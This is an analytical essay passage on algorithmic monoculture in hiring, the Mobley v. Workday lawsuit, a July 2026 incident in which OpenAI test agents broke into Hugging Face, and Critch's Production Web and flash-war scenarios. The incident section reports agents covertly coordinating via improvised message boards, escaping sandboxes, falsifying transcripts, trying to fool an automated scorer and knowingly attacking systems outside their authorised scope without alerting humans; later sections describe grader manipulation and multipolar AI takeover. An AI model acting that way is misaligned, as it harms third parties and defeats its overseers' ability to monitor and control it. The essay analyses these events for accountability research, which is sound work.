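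Only some common models of error meet these conditions. With one pattern of error and 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, sharing a ranking has no effect. Under the theorem, an algorithm could also be so accurate that everyone gains from sharing it.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one example with two firms and three candidates, the firms lose about 4 per cent by sharing the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

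*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the loss. When each employer chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the employers together get at least half the best total they could achieve. This holds for any number of employers and sources, provided that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

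Their argument compares the best arrangement with the self-interested one. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom other employers, choosing earlier, hire in the self-interested one, then the self-interested arrangement includes at least half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from people who are still available when the employer that hires them in the best arrangement chooses. Each employer could then switch to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good as the available person it hires there. Since none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

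This guarantee is weak because it permits the loss of half the value, although Kleinberg and colleagues find it reassuring. It gets weaker if the sources often rank pairs of candidates in the wrong order, as a model with a systematic bias might.

Both results concern only the employers' gains. Two firms with one vacancy each will hire two people whether or not they share an algorithm, so the results cannot measure what happens to applicants.

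### Correlated errors in language models

An employer who wanted to avoid monoculture could buy a model from a different supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes, using more than 350 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

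Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study by Goel and colleagues that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested on hiring date from 2024. If the pattern has continued, later models will share even more errors.

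For the hiring test, Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated markets in which every employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but using models from different suppliers did not make the employers' decisions independent.

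Some employers might instead run several agents built on one model and let them vote. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code one model wrote was less varied than its training code, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve the problem. That work concerned code, not applicants, but it suggests that ten agents built on one model may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

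Using a second model to check the first has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Scores were sometimes especially inflated for models from the same company as the grader.

### The case for a shared model

Kim and colleagues' work also includes some of the best evidence in favour of shared models. They simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one vacancy, and gave the applicants preferences among the firms. Applicants who found jobs liked them better when all the firms used the same model than in any other arrangement. A shared model concentrates offers on a few people, who can pick their favourite firm. The other firms then make offers to the next people on the list.

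Sharing a model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If each of the ten employers in the city has one vacancy, ten of the 100 applicants will be hired and 90 won't, however the employers choose. When only three applicants go without an interview rather than 70, most of the additional people interviewed still aren't hired.

A shared model may also be fairer to people who can't send out many applications. When the simulated firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When the firms all used a single model, that person was only about twice as likely. Each independent judgement gives an applicant another chance, which favours people with time to apply to more firms.

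However, the result about preferred jobs is an average over people who found a job, and is no comfort to an applicant whom the model misjudges. If the employers keep the model next year, the same person will probably be rejected again, whereas independent errors would affect different people.

Greater accuracy can outweigh the loss of variety among models. Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though these models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones did. Of the arrangements that used language models, the worst for firms was for all of them to share one randomly chosen model, much as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts.

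A shared model is also easier to audit than a group of managers. Someone who wants to know how ten managers treat applicants over 50 must study each of them, and the managers may not know their own reasons. With a shared model, the investigator could submit thousands of invented CVs that differ only in age, and a single correction would reach every employer. New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms. But auditing employers one at a time won't reveal that they reject the same people, and Kim and colleagues note that studies of firms sharing an algorithm are rare.

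Human judgements are correlated too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together about 8 percentage points more often than expected by chance, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often than chance. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two doctors are too few to support a general comparison between people and machines, but the result undermines the assumption that human decisions are independent.

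Prejudice in hiring varies from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Kline and colleagues in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a prejudiced manager at one of those firms may get a fair hearing at another firm. If both firms used the same biased model, the applicant would lose that second chance.

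### "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism"

A wrong prediction about someone can cause the outcome it predicted. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", a story Critch and Russell use to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, scientists release an algorithm that predicts things about people from available information. Employers use it to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to crime. The police arrest them, and the arrests appear to confirm the prediction.

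Checking the predictor's accuracy could be misleading, because hiring and policing both supply its data and the harm it does to people makes its forecasts come true more often. An investigator would need to know what would have happened to the rejected applicants if someone had hired them, but when every employer follows the predictor, there are no such cases to study.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide whether a vendor can be the author of this kind of harm. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen applications. The federal judge Rita Lin summarised his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that from 2017 onwards he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday and got none of them. He said he submitted one application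 at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. But the law counts an employer's agents as employers, and in July 2024 she ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent.

The judge based her reasoning on Mobley's allegation that employers had delegated choosing and rejecting applicants, traditionally their own job, to Workday's tools. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her conclusion that, on these allegations, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying employers' criteria by rote.

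Lin also saw no meaningful distinction between human and software decision-makers for this purpose, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Otherwise, an employer could hand its discriminatory decisions to a program, and the program's creators would escape liability. She added that many software vendors are not agents, because employers haven't delegated traditional functions to them.

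The ruling dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept his disparate impact claims. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. Lin was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for the claims to proceed. Workday says they are false. In *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson told ITPro that Workday's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

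In June 2026 Lin largely refused another request to dismiss the case and let claims under California law and federal disability law go ahead, as reported in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She rejected Workday's argument that California's law should not apply to jobs and applicants in other states. The applicants also argue that the software relies on indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

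In September the applicants asked the court to let them sue as a class over age, sex, disability and race discrimination (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

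This procedural dispute is largely about monoculture. The applicants contend that Workday's products apply common screening logic across employers, as lawyers explain on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. If they are right, a court could treat a huge number of rejections as the effect of one system with one maker, but if each employer used the tools differently, the rejections look more like decisions by separate employers. Workday told The Spokesman-Review, in *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, that some clients who use its hiring software do not use its AI tools. Workday says it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024.

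Even if the applicants won completely, the law would not cover some homogenisation. Suppose every employer in a city uses a model that gives low scores to CVs with unusual layouts. The rejected applicants may have no age, race or disability in common, in which case they could not bring a claim like Mobley's. Bommasani and colleagues found that outcomes were more homogeneous for individuals than for racial groups, which suggests that such cases may be common.

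### Who could have prevented the rejections

By Shah and colleagues' single-change definition, the exclusion of applicants by all ten employers is not structural. An applicant is shut out only if every employer rejects her, so any one of them could prevent this by offering her an interview. If one employer stopped using the shared model and judged independently, the share of applicants with no interview would fall from 70 per cent to 49 per cent. In the jammed lane, by contrast, one company's withdrawal would have changed nothing.

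However, an employer has little reason to make that change. It would still conduct 30 interviews, possibly with weaker candidates. In the clinic example, an employer that went back to its manager while its rival kept the algorithm would lose £200 a year on average.

The vendor could correct a bias against older applicants for all its customers at once, so if that bias is the harm, one party could have prevented it. But the corrected model would still give every employer the same list, and 70 people would still get no interview. To change that, the vendor would have to give different employers different rankings, which might mean selling some of them a worse one.

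Either harm can happen without anyone intending it. Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate, and an employer who rejects 70 people usually doesn't know what the other nine employers are doing. But a vendor that kept selling its model unchanged after an audit showed it was biased would be knowingly accepting the result.

Whether anyone is primarily accountable depends on why the employers rejected the same applicants. If the applicants prove their case, Workday will be an author much as RealPage was, as a shared vendor whose product affected decisions across a market. Employers would share the responsibility, since under the rule repeated in Lin's order they cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. But if the employers had bought models from ten competing companies, and the models made similar errors because they had all become more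 accurate in similar ways, no vendor would be responsible for the overlap. Applicants would have ten companies to sue instead of one, but they might not get many more interviews than if the employers had all used the same vendor.

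## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI, which ran them, had meant to keep them apart. Employers that share a screening model, by contrast, can all reject the same applicant without communicating.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

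OpenAI gave its full account in August, in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published theirs the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential material.

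The agents left far more text than three people could read, so Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Many of their figures are therefore rough estimates.

### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve secret data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities, and relied on sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, to keep the agents off the internet. But all the sandboxes could connect to one shared service that supplied software packages.

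Agents had been misusing this service for months. On 12 May, during a training exercise, an agent that was missing a file guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

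On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not yet aware that the board existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

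### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95 per cent of those that later attacked Hugging Face ran an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the rebuilt service and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages this way, and about 1,200 had joined in by 13 July. The agent that asked for help did not know that others had started a separate message board about five hours earlier.

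The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without using the specified flaws. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI had set up an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore began looking for a way to fool the scorer.

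One agent became a prominent organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little time left to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, and all the falsifications appeared to be small tests.

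The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next morning it got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data. After another agent repeated this, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over the next two days, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private data, including four collections of source code.

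About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, after a new alert about activity in its own systems. Its responders found that the agents had collected some of the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

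### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The researchers had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

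Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and most of the agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Both accounts describe agents that attacked Hugging Face in order to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The transcripts published in August contradict Fortune's July claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the test's target, not Hugging Face. Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

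A few agents showed some restraint. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it regarded the plan as manipulation. But ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of its intentions because it may not match how the model makes its choices, as Lee and Park found with pricing. But many agents in this attack wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and then did so. If an AI system can knowingly accept anything, it is reasonable to say that these agents knowingly accepted the intrusion.

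### How groups of agents fail

The attack does not fit neatly into the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues describe: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The agents' use of the message board most resembles collusion, in which agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete, because they worked together when OpenAI wanted to measure what each could do alone. But the agents were not competitors, because one could succeed without another failing.

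Hammond and colleagues also warn of "emergent agency", in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. The message board provides an example. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent working alone could never learn how the scorer had handled its submission. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported to the others after its run ended. One such program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this information, although the agent that had left the program gained nothing from it.

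Hammond and colleagues tested whether models that had each learned a sensible rule could fail together. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose what to do. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5 per cent) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent) after it.

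The natural explanation is that each rule works only if everyone follows it. However, Hammond and colleagues do not report how either copy performed alone or with a copy trained the same way, so the extra training might have made the models worse drivers in general. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when they published the experiment in 2025.

Their experiment on automated graders is closer to what happened at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When it believed another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the score 4 per cent of the time, and it got the grader to award 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. It never tried this when it believed the grader was human. Because the training documents had mentioned this kind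 of manipulation, the experiment does not show how often an ordinary model would cheat. The agents in July similarly put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer but rarely wrote about deceiving people.

Groups can also do things that their members would not or could not do separately. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Jones and colleagues in which a capable but cautious model and a weaker, less cautious one together completed harmful tasks that neither completed reliably alone.

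Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, write that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another. A test of one ExploitGym agent in an otherwise empty sandbox could not have revealed a message board with 1,200 users. But it might have revealed an agent trying to break out, which OpenAI's staff had already seen agents do.

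### Looking for an author

The agent that found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers is the most plausible single author of the attack, but it did not plan it. It apparently acted on another agent's request for credentials, and different agents organised the later stages.

The agent that found the credentials was probably replaceable. Agents repeatedly invented message boards between May and July, and on 9 July two agents independently took control of the machines surrounding their sandboxes. On 19 July, agents running a third model, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator privileges. Nobody has rerun the test without the agent that found the credentials, but so many others were searching for the same things that removing it might have delayed the attack by only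 a few hours.

The group had leaders, a division of labour and ways to veto a plan, so it arguably acted as a unit. Yet the agents joined the attack for different reasons, and some had only a vague hope of finding something useful. A group like this also can't answer to a court or regulator. By early on 12 July, all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators had stopped running.

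ExploitGym's designers accidentally contributed to the attack. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The impossible tasks clearly encouraged cheating, but the designers aren't responsible for the agents breaking into Hugging Face to look for answers.

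Several other parties made the attack easier. The shared service had flaws that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed. The chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud company, told Reuters that a Modal customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run programs on its machines (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents used it as a base.

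OpenAI is nevertheless the obvious party to hold primarily accountable. It trained the models, started the agents, disabled the safeguards and ran the shared service, and it could have stopped the test at any time. Similarly, if a farmer's cattle push through a fence and trample a neighbour's wheat, the neighbour can expect the farmer to answer for the damage even though nobody intended it, because he kept the cattle and the fence, especially if the cattle had escaped before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That is a good reason not to call OpenAI an intending party, but it does not make the company less accountable.

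Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question OpenAI and impose consequences. OpenAI has explained itself at length, but has mostly decided for itself what to disclose. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its remedies were adequate, the questions most relevant to the company's responsibility. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address its causes. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability, and said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

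### Misalignment or structural risk

In its summary, OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (OpenAI). The actions fit Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, since the agents knowingly did something harmful that their developer did not intend.

The training records support this description. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and again succeeded. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the experimental model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between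 agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

Training had therefore taught the model some of the habits it used in July. OpenAI believes the message boards developed from exercises in which agents worked together through an official tool, and that later rewards reinforced the use of improvised versions.

One argument for calling the attack structural is that the agents influenced one another. Most agents that spent time on the board joined the attack, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason. The agent that refused on ethical grounds made no visible difference. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. None of these would normally cause a break-in by itself.

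The combination may not have been so rare. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and people have reported similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security contractor, were separate from this one. Separate incidents can still have similar causes. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

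Whether the attack was structural by Shah and colleagues' single-change definition depends on what counts as one AI system, as it did with the five cooling controllers beside the river. If each agent is a separate system, correcting one would have left about 699 attackers. If all the copies of a model are one system, correcting the experimental model would have removed about 95 per cent of the attackers, including those that found the way in. It makes more sense to count the copies together, because they had the same training and one developer could correct them all, and on that count the attack fails the definition. If knowingly accepting the intrusion counts as intending the harm, the attack also fails the slow-cause definition, which requires that no human or AI system intended it.

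Misalignment is therefore the better label, although the interaction between agents explains why the harm grew so large. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that changing the whole system might greatly reduce such attacks. When the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI supplies with Codex, its coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and a model that behaves well in a new test may still behave differently after receiving messages from a thousand other agents.

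### What OpenAI could have changed

Even if no single agent could have stopped the attack, OpenAI had several opportunities to do so. It could have removed the tasks that no model had ever solved, kept the tests paused after the compromise in early July, or cut the agents off from the shared service, as it did on 20 July. Any of these changes might have prevented the attack, though the agents might have found another route.

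Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since extended a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and says the extended system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

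The company made that estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the responders who traced the 27 June alert to the message board let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

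## The Production Web, a story of extinction with no single cause

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of the Production Web, an imagined network of automated firms that trade with one another until they have used up what people need to live. No company could end this catastrophe by stopping its own work, the way OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its own test.

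Critch uses this fictional story to try to persuade researchers that AI could wipe out humanity through a multipolar failure, a catastrophe produced by many AI-equipped parties, none of them dominant. A story can show that such a sequence of events is coherent, but how likely the sequence is depends on whether each step would happen in a real economy.

### From management software to extinction

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", programs that analyze a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their teams and settle quarrels. Firms that leave decisions to people fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

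Automated firms close deals faster than firms that wait for people, and they form a small economy by trading with one another. It includes firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these firms can supply all of one another's needs. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

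Most people are better off at this point, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and government auditors lose the payment records they might have used to find out what the firms were doing. The courts can't help either, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

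By the time people agree that the web is a danger, they cannot shut it down, because it is well defended and they depend on it for their basic needs. The firms no longer have any reason to keep people content, and as they continue to produce, they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need more than machines do.

The crucial step is when the web becomes self-sufficient. A steelworks today depends at least indirectly on human customers, because people buy the cars and fridges made from its steel. In the web, the steelworks sells to a robot factory, the robot factory sells to a mine, and the mine sells ore to the steelworks, so none of them loses money when people become poor or ill.

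Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023 to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. They compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They liken people's dependence on the web to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees to eat. They also point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate.

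In the 2021 version each firm roughly aimed to maximise production, whereas in the 2023 retelling it pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. The ending is also less certain. People still have to decide when and how to stop the web, and in the best case stopping it causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

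### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls the process behind the disaster a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people can be in front at different times. Critch adds that it may be easier to keep one member away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that person to leave the group.

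To make the same point about AI, Critch rewrites the Production Web with different parties taking different steps. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports from its firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract those firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must do the same or lose influence. Citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

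The fastest variant also ends with everyone dead, and takes only a year or two. A cryptocurrency company releases free bargaining software, and people use it to build programs that go into business on their own. The programs hire carpenters and robots to build free houses, which delights almost everyone. Some of the programs then start to cover the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out.

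Critch argues that competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps the process on course, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the heating comes on, and the temperature returns to its setting. In the Production Web, a firm that slows down to consult its human staff loses business to faster firms, so the economy as a whole keeps moving towards automation, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. If Critch is right, someone who identifies the loop can predict the outcome without knowing the details, and may be able to change the outcome by weakening the loop.

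The variants illustrate this claim but can't test it, because Critch chose how each of them ends. Real competition does not always push standards down. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the middle and to the top, as well as to the bottom. A later reviewer considered the post one of the most important on its subject but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Nearly all the scenarios assume that much of the economy will always make the most efficient change available, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that automates.

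Critch describes two compatible explanations of the extinction. The first is the combined behaviour of many agents, each of which played a significant part. This suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming humanity. The second is competitive pressure, which first took control away from people and then drove them extinct. This suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary. He also thinks some RAAPs are good, and endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield to use competition to produce better regulation of AI.

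### Flash wars

In Critch's story of a "flash war", two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons. Each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the monitoring systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officials watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate if it indicates an attack. A system then malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone.

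An engineer could reasonably call this an accident, but a false alarm can cause a world war only if countries have arranged to respond to it with full force. Critch says that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" can both describe the same event, and that each description suggests a way to make it less likely. Engineers can build a more reliable detector, while diplomats can reduce the distrust that led to the threats. The 2010 stock market crash can also be described in two ways, as one firm's careless sale or as the failure of a market that had become fragile.

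A commenter on the post suggested a version in which nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Both governments leave military decisions to AI advisers that are loyal but poor at bargaining. The advisers sincerely recommend commitments to retaliate at the slightest provocation, and the governments agree because the advisers have been right about so much else. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to be trusted with the weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The first commenter replied that leaders might misjudge this, especially if they were rushing to keep up with a rival.

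### Christiano's objection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also commented on the post, and objected to the Production Web by asking what had become of the shareholders. An AI system is aligned with its owner if it tries to do what the owner wants, and shareholders want to receive their profits and stay alive to spend them. Christiano argued that a firm run by aligned systems could join the web, automate everything and produce as efficiently as its rivals while still paying its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He concluded that the individual firms in the story must be misaligned, in which case researchers could prevent the disaster by learning to align individual systems.

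Critch might answer that firms that spend money on people will lose out to firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 per cent of her income in an economy where the average is 99 per cent. He said her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

A more exact estimate favours his argument. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the saver's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, so her share of the economy falls by about a third. The table applies the same formula to other savers.

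| Fraction of income saved | Growth in the saver's wealth | Share of the economy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

The person who saves 95 per cent loses some influence but becomes thousands of times richer. Christiano expected that keeping people safe and at their present standard of living would take only a small part of such an economy's income. He added that taxes typically transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers.

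However, the formula assumes that everyone earns the same return on savings, whereas Critch was worried about firms that earn more because they do not stop to consult people. If a cautious firm grows half as fast as the economy, it will have grown only 100-fold by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, and its share will have fallen by 99 per cent. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on human control slowing firms down very little.

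### Critch's reply

Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run. He expected the damage to come earlier, from the difficulty of getting competitors to slow down together. In his example, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the executive still understands what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back their meetings, but they reach no agreement, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach.

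Critch also preferred to measure alignment on a scale, and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks, because a tiny shortfall can matter if it recurs often enough. For example, 0.9999 is almost 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times gives a number very close to zero.

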